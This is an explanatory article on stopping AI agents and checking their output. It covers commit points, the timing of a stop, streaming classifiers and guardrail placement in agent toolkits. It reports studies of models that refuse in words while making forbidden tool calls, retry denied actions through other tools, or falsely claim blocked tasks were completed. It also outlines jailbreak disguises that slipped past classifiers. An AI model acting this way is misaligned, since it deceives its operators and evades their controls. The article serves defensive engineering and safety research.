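# What blocking an AI agent's answer prevents, and what stopping a running agent involves

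## How an agent acts, and when a stop comes too late

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (an email account, a command line, a payment service) and use the results to choose its next step. Stopping an agent can mean withholding its answer, holding one of its actions for approval, cancelling the run, or ending the program. Some of these operations prevent harm, while others happen after the harm and change only what the operator sees on the screen. Whether a stop prevents harm depends on how the loop works and how soon each action becomes final.

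### Once round the loop

A language model by itself produces only text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the program around the model a *harness*. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any actions requested in it, returns the results and repeats. A *tool call* is a request for an action, written as structured text that names a tool and gives the details. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt machines, gives the example of email. A model told to send an email outputs a request to send it, and the email goes out only if a program with access to the account executes that request.

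Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the loop in its developer documentation with a programming example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the model requests the test command, the harness runs it, and three tests fail. In the second, the model requests two files to read. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, the model replies that the bug is fixed without making a tool call, which ends the loop. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's own toolkit. The software runs any tool calls the model makes, calls the model again, and returns a result once the model gives a final answer and no tool calls remain.

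The file therefore changed one turn before the user had any answer to read. If Anthropic's limit on the number of turns were set to two, this run would end before the edit. If it were set to three, the edit would go through and the run would then end, leaving the user with a changed file and an error instead of a closing message. A check that reads only the final answer can't prevent edits like this, because they are made before there is an answer to check.

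Tools can start even earlier, while the model is still writing its reply. Joshi describes a common arrangement in which the harness starts a read-only call, such as opening a file, as soon as the call's details are complete, but holds calls that change something until the reply ends. Joshi makes this restriction a rule because a reply can break off halfway and the harness may have to discard it.

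### Side effects and the commit point

A *side effect* is a change that a tool call makes outside the conversation, such as deleting a file. Reading a file has no side effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in software for building agents, defines the *commit point* as the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke its action by itself.

For an email, the commit point is the handover to the mail server for delivery. Until then the message is a draft that can be discarded without consequence. Afterwards, the agent's email tool cannot reliably recall it. For a card payment, the commit point is the capture request, through which the merchant collects money that the customer's bank has so far only reserved. A refund can follow, but it is a second transaction. Khan does not count computation before the commit point, or a request still waiting for permission,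 as execution. If an agent spends ten minutes composing a disastrous email, it can be stopped at any time during those ten minutes.

Text does harm when someone reads it or acts on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a report for which the consulting firm Deloitte charged an Australian government department A$440,000. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. Anyone who had checked the references before publication could have held the report back, which would have prevented the harm entirely.

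Software can close that gap by publishing text automatically. Wang and colleagues also describe a notification in which Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarized BBC news alerts about a darts semi-final and named a champion before the final had been played. The summary reached its audience in the same step that produced it. Delivery was a side effect with its own commit point, and no one checked the summary before that point.

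Wang and colleagues classify 60 incidents as failures that people can see but have no real opportunity to stop before they take effect. In 54 of them, the agent was leading the task instead of working with a person at each step. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common such failures are, because their two source repositories record only publicly reported cases. In one of the 54, someone used a request phrased as routine administration to get a financial firm's reconciliation agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left. Withholding the agent's final message could have concealed the export but not prevented it.

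### The operations that people call stopping

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing an agent's actions under interruptibility. It also says whoever controls the environment the agent runs in must, when necessary, halt the agent's execution and revert its effects. Halting and reverting are separate tasks, and each involves several operations.

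| Operation | What it acts on | When it can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Output block | Text that the model has already written | Before anyone reads or uses the text |
| Approval pause | A tool call that the harness has not yet executed | Before the harness runs the call |
| Cancel | Running code, which may have to notice the request and obey it | Before the commit point, if the code obeys in time |
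| Kill | A process, which ends without cooperating | Before the commit point |
| Revoking credentials | The passwords and digital keys that tool calls depend on | Before the outside service accepts the call |
| Rollback | Stored data, which an operator returns to an earlier state | After the commit point, while a good copy survives |
| Compensation | The consequences of an effect, through a new action such as a refund | After the commit point, if an offsetting action exists |

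Pausing an agent for approval does not end its run. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, a person approves or rejects the pending action, and the same run then resumes. A rejection blocks only that call. Anthropic notes that the model then receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Agentao* (2026) describes an embeddable harness that tries to prevent such workarounds by telling the model, after a denied or cancelled call, not to retry the action by other means. The model may not follow that instruction, so a separate control must block any other route to the same effect.

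A cancel works best between tool calls. *Sema Code* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for coding agents, lists four phases in which an interrupt can arrive. If it comes after the model has produced a plan but before execution begins, the software marks every pending operation as cancelled. If it comes just before a particular tool starts, the software skips that tool. If it comes after all the tools have finished, the software does not begin another round. In these three phases no tool is running, so the harness can stop by not starting the next step. The remaining phase, during a tool call, is harder because other code is already running. *Agentao* passes a cancel signal to the tools that support one, which leaves open what happens to a tool that does not.

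Revoking a credential needs no cooperation from the model. Perez points out that conventional software executes the tool calls, so closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model writes. But this blocks only actions that use that account or connection. When an operator cuts off one tool, the agent's program may retry, substitute another tool, or send the task through a different channel.

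A stop order typed into the chat doesn't directly affect any of this machinery. It works only if the model reads it and then makes no further tool calls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that even a convincing instruction does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

### The timing condition

A stop prevents an effect only if

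*time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the stop < time left before the commit point*

with both sides counted from the same moment. Delivery ends when the acting code has halted, which can be some time after the operator pressed the button. Each effect has its own commit point, so a single stop can be too late for one and in time for the next.

Suppose an agent is handling a customer's order and has the price wrong. In this invented timeline, measured from the model's first tool call, a confirmation email reaches the mail server at 2 seconds, the payment capture is due at 15, and the final text is due at 20. An operator watching the log notices the wrong price at 4 seconds, takes 6 seconds to decide, and sends a cancel that takes 1 second to take effect. The code stops at 11 seconds, too late to prevent the email but in time to prevent the payment. If the operator had taken 11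 seconds to decide, the code would have stopped at 16 seconds, after the payment went through. An output block on the final text could not act until 20 seconds. Without the cancel, it would withhold only the agent's closing summary, after the email had been sent and the card charged.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of this condition into a control system for groups of agents. The system measures time from the decision, so it excludes the time taken to notice the problem. It counts a stop as preventing an effect only if the command can be planned and delivered to the machine concerned before the earliest moment the effect can happen. It allows 50 milliseconds for planning and uses an upper estimate for delivery, which is 400 milliseconds by default. With that default, the system treats an effect due in less than 450 milliseconds as too soon to prevent.

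That estimate came from pilot runs, in which the 99th-percentile delay (the delay that only one command in a hundred exceeded) was between 187 and 329 milliseconds. In the main runs, it reached 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site. A delivery time measured under light load can therefore be far too low for a busy system, which is also where people are likely to notice a runaway agent late.

Zhan and colleagues tried the system on a smart-home service in which a corrupted schedule led an assistant to send wrong commands to a desk lamp. In a typical run with a late alert, 7 wrong commands had already taken effect when the alert came. Another 13 could still be prevented, the first due 7.6 seconds later. Even a stop command that took 2.3 seconds to arrive would be in time to prevent them all. A person who needed ten seconds to read the alert and decide would be too late for at least one. This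 hardly matters for a lamp, but the same delay could let a wrong payment through.

Automatic limits have delays too. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap what a run may spend, but the software can count the cost of a model reply only when the reply arrives. The reply that reaches the cap still completes, so spending can exceed the cap by the price of that reply, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop.

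One way to meet the condition is to make the left side smaller, with faster detection or a machine that decides without waiting for a person. The other is to push the commit point back with an approval pause. If the harness will not execute the payment until someone answers, the decision can take a minute or a day. Khan therefore defines a sound pause as one whose length makes no difference, but in Khan's tests a neighbouring action went ahead during some pauses. The condition does not cover rollback and compensation, because they begin after the commit point. What they can recover depends on what the action left intact.

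### Two questions for any stop

Anyone assessing an attempted stop first needs to establish which effects had already passed their commit points when it arrived, and then whether it reached the code that was acting. Even a quick cancel may not reach that code, because an agent is spread over several machines that often belong to different firms.

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Each halt is partial. If the model's provider stops it from answering, the agent's program keeps running, as do tool calls already under way. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, someone or something can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators would need, and it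 doesn't undo messages already sent or orders already placed. The person who notices the problem may control only one of these places, and it may not be the one where the agent needs to be halted.

Stopping an agent can be difficult even within a single harness. Joshi's core rule is modest, requiring only that no new tool and no new request to the model start after a stop, but Joshi's own harness failed at least one part of the matching checklist item.

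Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident-management bot repeatedly sent out field technicians in error. When staff tried to stop the bot, it kept dispatching technicians, evidently because their attempts had not reached the code that was issuing the orders. Halting the bot afterwards did not recall the technicians who were already on the road.

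## A chat answer checked while it is being written

An output block works best on a chatbot without tools, which can do harm only through its text. Each piece of text passes its commit point when it reaches the user. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each *token* (a short word or part of a longer one) soon after the model produces it. Streaming lets the user start reading sooner, but the beginning of an answer passes its commit point before the model has written the end.

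The check is usually a classifier, a program that scores text for harmful content and is often a language model itself. Developers can run it on the whole answer or on parts of it, before or after the user sees the text.

### Hold, check in chunks, or show first

The safest design withholds the answer until the model has finished writing it and the classifier has scored it. The software then shows the user either the answer or a refusal. The user sees no part of a blocked answer, and the classifier has the full context when it scores. This is the default in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding such checks.

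The drawback of holding back text until it is checked is that the user waits longer. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The first token took an average of 3.68 seconds with streaming off, and 7.4 seconds at worst, compared with an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming on. The streaming setting showed text before checking it, so the test compares holding back the whole answer with holding back nothing. The wait for an answer checked in chunks would fall somewhere between.

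With chunks, the software collects a stretch of text and releases it only if it passes a check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the chunk at 200 tokens. The software checks each new chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one, so that the classifier can score a sentence that crosses the boundary. If a chunk fails, the software sends an error and ends the stream. The user never receives the failed chunk but keeps everything before it.

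At 80 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill, and a half-second check brings the wait for the first words to 3 seconds. A 50-token chunk would cut the wait to about 1.1 seconds but require four times as many checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same trade-off for its own buffer setting. Small chunks also give the classifier less text to judge. With NVIDIA's settings, it scores at most 250 tokens at a time, so a dangerous explanation spread thinly over a long answer may pass every check. To save time, Cisco's software holds the first 1,024 bytes, then scans each time the text has grown by 500 characters, using only pattern rules. These rules can spot the format of a card number but are poor at recognizing a harmful explanation in ordinary words.

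The fastest design shows the text first and checks it afterwards. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services, describes an asynchronous mode that sends chunks of text to the user immediately while the check runs in the background. If the check finds a problem, the software blocks only the chunks that follow. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar option, in which the warning may be late but arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The stream then stops, and Microsoft advises customers to build their applications to remove the text already on the screen.

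By default, both cloud companies check text before displaying it. NVIDIA's toolkit, once a developer turns on streaming, by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it. A developer who changes only that setting to make a chatbot feel faster therefore moves from the safest design to the least safe.

### How much text gets out

When the software shows text before checking it, a rough estimate of the exposure is

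*text shown before the block ≈ generation speed × checking delay + chunk size*

Chunk size affects how much offending text the user can see, because the check cannot start until the chunk is complete, and the offending passage may begin with the chunk's first token. The model keeps writing to the screen during the check. At 80 tokens a second, a half-second delay exposes about 40 tokens, or about 30 English words, not counting the chunk itself. This delay includes the time needed to score the text and halt the stream.

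The table gives the estimate for several arrangements, all with the same speed and half-second check. The estimate uses four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English. The 50-character interval is the default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, although the table covers the case where the text appears before the check.

| Arrangement | Most offending text shown before the block |
|---|---|
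| Score every token while the display continues | About 40 tokens |
| Check every 50 characters while the display continues | About 52 tokens |
| Show 200 tokens, then wait for the check before showing more | 200 tokens |
| Check every 200 tokens while the display continues | About 240 tokens |
| Check each chunk before showing it | None from the chunk that fails |

These figures are worst cases. If the offending passage is equally likely to start anywhere in a 200-token chunk, the average exposure with a continuing display is about 140 tokens instead of 240. Smaller chunks reduce exposure until most of it comes from the check's delay, after which only a faster check makes much difference. NVIDIA's documented sequence corresponds to the row with 200 tokens, since the toolkit moves to the next chunk only after the previous one has passed. Microsoft's limit of 1,000 characters is about 250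 tokens, which take around three seconds to generate at this speed.

Even a short delay in stopping an answer can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a guarded version of its Claude model with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The researchers then found that the classifier had caught the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag, or 1.6 seconds of text at 80 tokens a second. That was enough text to make the attack look like a complete success.

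### When part of an answer is enough

Whether 40 tokens matter depends on what they contain. The opening of a long technical procedure is often a preamble that teaches the reader nothing useful. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs accurate, detailed answers to the great majority of the questions that arise. In a simplified model, they treat such a project as a chain of steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If only detailed answers counted, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They present the model as an illustration, since real steps aren't independent or equally hard.

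A classifier can also stop a long answer partway through. Streaming Content Monitor, presented in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), scores each token as it arrives and ends the answer once the number of harmful tokens reaches a set limit. On average, it needed only the first 18% of an answer to perform about as well as classifiers that had the whole text. For a 500-token answer that is 90 tokens, so most of a long set of instructions would never appear.

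A password, a home address, a card number, an insult or the name of a confidential source takes up only a few tokens. If the text is shown before it is checked, the harm is done before the check can respond. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in its asynchronous mode, because software can replace a card number with asterisks only before sending the text to the user.

Retraction helps more than just ending the stream, at least with a human reader. In half a second, the model produces about 30 words, while someone who reads four words a second gets through two. The reader may miss most of the passage if the application removes it promptly, but can still read all 30 words if the application only stops adding text. Removal doesn't affect screenshots or copies that another program has saved. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on interface design, recommends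 removing the offending passage and visibly marking the removal, but calls this an improvement rather than a fix.

Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but this promise may not cover protected material that the asynchronous filter detects late. In Microsoft's example, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's result applies to a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters that the application may already have displayed.

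### What Anthropic's classifiers stopped, and at what cost

Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers, one to score the user's prompt and one to score the answer. At every token, the second classifier estimated from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. When the score passed a threshold, the software blocked the output and stopped the stream. The researchers trained both classifiers, which were language models, on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

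On a test set of chemical-weapons jailbreaks that included methods absent from the training data, the model blocked 95% of attempts with classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers wrongly blocked few answers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

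Those figures are for the two classifiers together. A separate comparison, on a sample of the outside attackers' prompts, suggests how much the output classifier contributed. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model with only its own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But these numbers come from an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product.

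By January 2026, Anthropic had a successor that needed less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the pair with a classifier that scores each part of the answer together with the prompt. To save computing, the researchers put a linear probe in front of it. A probe is a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing, so it adds almost no computing. It monitors every exchange, and when its score is high enough, the software runs a second classifier, trained from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores.

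The researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of all queries wrongly flagged was probably lower. The new system used 3.5% as much computing as the version of the older design that the researchers tested beside it. If that version used about as much computing as the one Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model, though the two papers measure this slightly differently.

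Outside attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer on more than five of eight target questions. No attack reached that level on all eight. Attackers had found 13 such weaknesses in the pair of classifiers in 695,000 attempts, and two in an intermediate design in 226,000. Counts of one and two are too small to show which of the newer designs is stronger, but there is good evidence that a check using very little extra compute can match one that uses much more.

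In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing, even if the answer had already given away most of its content. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks work. The probe also needs several tokens of evidence, because the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single odd word would not end a harmless answer. This averaging can let a little more text through before the probe flags a harmful one.

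Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes this kind of interruption for developers who use Claude through the company's programming interface. When a streaming classifier intervenes, the answer ends midway with a marker that gives "refusal" as the reason. The response still contains the text written up to then, so the application has to handle the fragment on the screen. It must also remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because further requests with the same history will also be refused. The server reports the request as successful, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss these refusals.

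### Output checks that streaming turns off

A company may configure an output check that does not run on streamed answers. Many companies route requests through a gateway, a server between their application and the model that applies the same rules to all traffic. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, tells customers that its output guardrails do not run when the answer is streamed. The guardrails need the complete text, and streaming delivers the beginning before the rest has been written. TrueFoundry suggests turning streaming off or having the application check the assembled answer after it arrives. Checking afterward can keep the text out of later steps, but not from a user who has already seen it.

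Other gateways run the check but don't enforce it. Portkey checks a streamed answer after the last token has gone out, then sends the verdict as an extra piece of data and leaves the application to act on it. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway checks the streamed answer and logs the result, but the user receives the full text whatever the check found, so a logged violation can be mistaken for a block. On the other, the gateway holds the whole answer until the check is complete, so the answer no longer streams.

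Developers can find out by streaming a harmless test phrase that the check should reject and recording what reaches the user. A test of the classifier alone would miss this fault, just as it would have missed the 128 extra tokens at Anthropic.

### What a check on the answer catches and misses

The main argument for checking the answer is that this examines what the model wrote, while a check on the prompt has to predict what the model will do with it. A patient may ask an ordinary question about a medicine and receive an invented dose, which nothing in the prompt would have indicated. Deliberate attacks can also be hard to detect from the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that scatter a forbidden question across a computer program in harmless-looking fragments and ask the model to reassemble it. The attack often becomes detectable only when the model begins to answer and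 puts the fragments together.

A classifier that sees only the answer can also be fooled. Attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", or to write in riddles whose meaning depended on the prompt, so the answer looked innocent by itself. Anthropic's newer system therefore scores the answer and prompt together, which made such disguises harder for attackers to find but did not eliminate them. Specialists working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

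An attacker who uses disguise to get past the check often gets a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without them, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Even a good classifier misses some harmful answers, and at the 95% measured in testing, it misses one attempt in twenty. If the chatbot only displays text, a missed answer reaches one reader, who can still doubt, ignore or check it. The consequences can be larger when the answer goes to a program instead of a person.

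### Text that software acts on

Some chat applications may load an image or fetch a preview as soon as a web address appears in an answer, without the user clicking anything. The request goes to whoever runs that address, and the address itself can contain details from the conversation. If the application removes the link half a second later, a person reading at four words a second might not have reached it, but the request has already gone out. Quick retraction, which is useful for displayed text because people read slowly, therefore does not prevent these requests.

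Generated code raises the same problem when an application runs it without waiting for a person. TrueFoundry's guidance on agents gives the example of a database command that covers more records than intended, which does damage when it runs, whether or not anyone reads it. The text then works like a tool call, even if the developer thinks of the product as a chatbot, and its commit point comes when the other program acts.

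The check therefore has to come before that program receives the text. TrueFoundry advises against streaming any step whose output feeds a tool, so that the output check can run on the complete text. Within a single stream, Cisco's software lets ordinary text through after its initial scan but holds the pieces of a tool call until the stream has ended. A chat application can similarly show a link as plain text, or wait to run code, until the check has passed.

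## A check on the final answer in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) lets developers who build agents check a run at several points. The check on the final answer comes last, so an agent can refund a customer and then have its answer blocked, leaving the customer with the refund and an error message.

### Where the checks run

OpenAI calls its automatic checks "guardrails." The developer writes each one as a function, which often asks a small, cheap model a yes-or-no question. If a guardrail finds a problem, it can stop the run with an error, which OpenAI calls a "tripwire."

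An *input guardrail* checks the user's message. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes two modes. In parallel mode, the default, the check and the agent start together. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools by the time the check rejects the message. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the message has passed, so a rejected message can't lead to any tool call, but every accepted message has to wait for the check.

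A *tool guardrail* runs each time the agent calls a particular tool. Before the tool runs, the guardrail receives the details of the call, such as the amount of a refund. It can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the run. Developers can also add a guardrail that runs after the tool and replaces its result before the model reads it, but the tool has already acted by then.

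An *approval* also happens after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the SDK applies a tool's approval rule when a call is about to execute. The rule can depend on the details of the call, so a developer could require a person's consent only for large refunds. Toolkits differ in whether the agent's other actions also pause while a call awaits approval.

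An *output guardrail* checks only the agent's final output. In a workflow with several agents, it runs only for the agent that writes the final answer, and input guardrails run only for the first agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need to check every tool call to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Tool guardrails apply to functions that the developer has written, but not to OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for running commands, editing files and operating a computer. They also don't cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. An agent with a guarded refund tool and an unguarded command line might therefore reach the payment service through the command line. Approvals do cover shell commands and file edits, so a developer can use them to block that route.

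OpenAI changes the SDK often, so the parallel default may have changed. Version 0.26.0 of the Python package was released on 24 November (OpenAI, 2026). The Python edition of *Guardrails* gives the same default as the JavaScript one, and *Release process/changelog* lists no change to it up to version 0.13.0. OpenAI's current guide describes both modes without naming the default, but its example explicitly turns parallel mode off, which would be unnecessary if blocking were the default. This is good but indirect evidence that the default still holds, and a developer who needs blocking should set it explicitly.

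The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* list a related fix that stops a streamed run from executing tools once an input guardrail is known to have failed. Before the fix, such a run could evidently start a tool even after the guardrail had caught a problem.

### A refund, an email and a blocked answer

Suppose a shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $100, and its developer enforces the rule with an output guardrail. A customer writes that their $240 headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. Times in this example are measured from when that message arrives.

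| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The agent looks up the order |
| 3 seconds | The payment service accepts a refund of $240 |
| 5 seconds | The mail server accepts an email confirming the refund |
| 7 seconds | The model finishes an answer saying that the $240 is on its way |
| 8 seconds | The output guardrail detects a refund above $100 and halts the run |

The SDK raises an error, and the shop's application controls what the customer sees. If it shows a standard apology, the customer is told that the assistant can't help with this request, even though the payment service has accepted the refund and the confirmation is on its way to the customer's inbox. The guardrail correctly detected a breach of the rule, but it did so five seconds after the refund had passed its commit point.

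The next table shows the result of applying the same rule at each of the other positions, assuming the input guardrail takes 4 seconds, a halt takes effect immediately, and the supervisor rejects the refund.

| Position of the check | Order lookup | Refund | Confirmation email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail, blocking | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |
| Input guardrail, parallel | Runs | Runs | Does not run |
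| Tool guardrail before the refund | Runs | Does not run | Does not run if the guardrail halts the run; otherwise depends on the model |
| Approval before the refund | Runs | Does not run | Depends on the model after the rejection |
| Tool guardrail after the refund | Runs | Runs | Does not run if the guardrail halts the run |
| Output guardrail | Runs | Runs | Runs |

In parallel mode, the result depends on how quickly the input guardrail finishes. A guardrail that took half a second would halt the run before the lookup, while one that took 6 seconds would be too late to stop even the email. The same settings could therefore protect the shop at quiet times but fail when the checking model is busy. Blocking mode removes this uncertainty but adds 4 seconds to every accepted request, so a permitted answer would pass the output guardrail at 12 seconds instead of 8.

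Blocking mode also has less information to work with. If the customer had asked for a refund on the order without giving the price, the message would have passed because the amount appears only in the order record. The output guardrail could miss the amount too, since the model might write "That's all sorted for you" without mentioning it. A tool guardrail is the best place for this rule because it receives the amount the agent is about to send to the payment service and can compare it with $100 in ordinary code, which takes almost no time and needs no second model.

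### When the customer asks again

After the block, the customer may not know that the refund went through. The confirmation may be in a spam folder, and a card refund can take days to appear on a statement. The apology looks like a refusal, so the customer opens a new chat and asks again. If the refund tool doesn't check for earlier refunds on the order, the agent can refund another $240 on the second run.

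The shop can prevent this by making the tool refuse a second refund for the same item. The shop's application can also tell the customer what happened, using its record of completed tool calls instead of the blocked text. A notice saying that the shop has issued a $240 refund but cannot show the rest of the reply would be more accurate than the apology.

Software can cause the same duplication without a second request from the customer. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a Python toolkit for building agents. In this toolkit, a check on a tool's result can prompt the model to redo the call. Pydantic warns that the tool's side effects have already happened by then and that the retry runs the tool again. With a refund tool, the retry could issue a second payment.

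Asking the model to rewrite its final answer is safer than asking it to repeat a tool call. Pydantic's output guardrail can send an unacceptable answer back to the model with an instruction. The model could then remove the unacceptable passage and still tell the customer about the refund. The guardrail can't do this with one of Pydantic's streaming methods, where parts of the answer may already have reached the user.

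### Checks before each call in other toolkits

Amazon's Strands toolkit lets developers attach functions, called hooks, to events in a run. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that a check on the model's prompts and answers does not cover the details of tool calls. AWS adds a hook that runs before each call and can cancel it, and another that runs afterwards and can replace the result.

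AWS's sample code would not stop the $240 refund. It sends each piece of text in the call to a content filter but skips numbers, so an amount supplied as a number would go unchecked. A content filter is also poorly suited to enforcing a spending limit. AWS also suggests rules tailored to the particular tool, and one such rule could limit the refund amount.

The hook that runs after a tool call carries another risk if a developer applies it to a refund tool. When the filter rejects a result, the sample code replaces it with a message marked as an error. The model would then receive an error for a refund that had gone through, and might request the refund again. Replacing a result is useful for a web search, where the aim is to keep bad content away from the model, but it can't reverse a payment.

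Pydantic's version of the parallel input check avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's default. The model starts work while the check runs, but no tool runs until the check passes. In the refund example, the order lookup would be ready at 1 second but held until the check rejected the message at 4 seconds, so no tool would run. An accepted request would be delayed by 3 seconds, compared with 4 in blocking mode. If the model needed 4 seconds to request its first tool, the check would add no delay. OpenAI's default avoids the remaining delay by letting tools act on a message that the check might still reject, which is a poor choice for an agent that can move money.

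Small programming errors can also disable a correctly placed check. Pydantic's toolkit currently treats a returned label such as "unsafe" as permission to continue, because Python counts non-empty text as true. It issues a warning, and a future release will raise an error. A misspelled tool name can leave the intended tool unguarded, and the toolkit warns about this only after a successful run. In one of OpenAI's JavaScript examples, a guardrail meant to reject maths homework has its condition reversed, so it allows maths homework and rejects everything else.

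### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

In the refund example, the answer at least revealed what the agent had done. If the agent politely refuses but does harm through its tool calls, an output guardrail has nothing to block in the answer. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and asked for forbidden actions, mostly using jailbreak prompts. In one case, a model requested a search of clinical data and an export of the results, then said it had to follow data protection rules.

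How often this happened depended heavily on the model and its standing instructions. With neutral instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in its final text but attempted a forbidden call in 21% of these runs. The figure fell to 7% when the instructions stressed safety and rose to 28% when they encouraged tool use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2%, 1% and 4%, in the same order. The other four models ranged from 1% to 9%.

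These percentages cover all runs, including those in which the model never refused. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those runs it also attempted a forbidden call. An output guardrail that checked only for harmful text would probably have passed all 211 answers. In some other runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its answer but put the real values in its tool calls.

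Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound because the researchers scored the final answer, which came after the tool calls. A model might have fetched private records and then declined to show them. The search would still be improper, but the records might never have reached the user. A refund or an export to an outside address would do the same harm whatever the model wrote afterwards. The simulated tools also lacked the access controls of a real system, and these rates do not apply to ordinary customers because the tests used jailbreak prompts.

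In a third of the runs, Cartagena and Teixeira used software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With neutral instructions, this reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden attempt ended with personal data in the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. They detected no reduction in attempts. But the software revealed the block to the model only by denying a call, and one attempt was enough for a run to count, so the test was unlikely to detect a deterrent effect.

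Some models seemed to rely on such a block. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and resolved to follow proper security practice, but then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether to allow it. The software blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers also report preliminary observations of models that retried a denied action with other tools, or claimed to have completed a task that the software had blocked. In the refund example, the customer could then receive an email confirming a refund that was never sent.

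Testing a model in chat does not show how it will behave with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five openly available models on the same harmful requests with and without tools, in separate runs. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run with tools. The lowest figure was for Command R 7B, which called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe, so the low figure reflects how rarely the model used tools more than any care in using them.

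Instructions that stressed safety reduced the share of chat refusals followed by an unsafe call from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. A shop could reasonably add such instructions, but it would still need a check on the refund amount.

Gupta and colleagues traced part of the difference to a pattern in the models' internal calculations that is associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Its strength also helped predict unsafe calls. When one unsafe run and one safe run were picked at random, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. That might be useful as an early warning, but it is too unreliable to be the only check before a payment. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called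 no tool.

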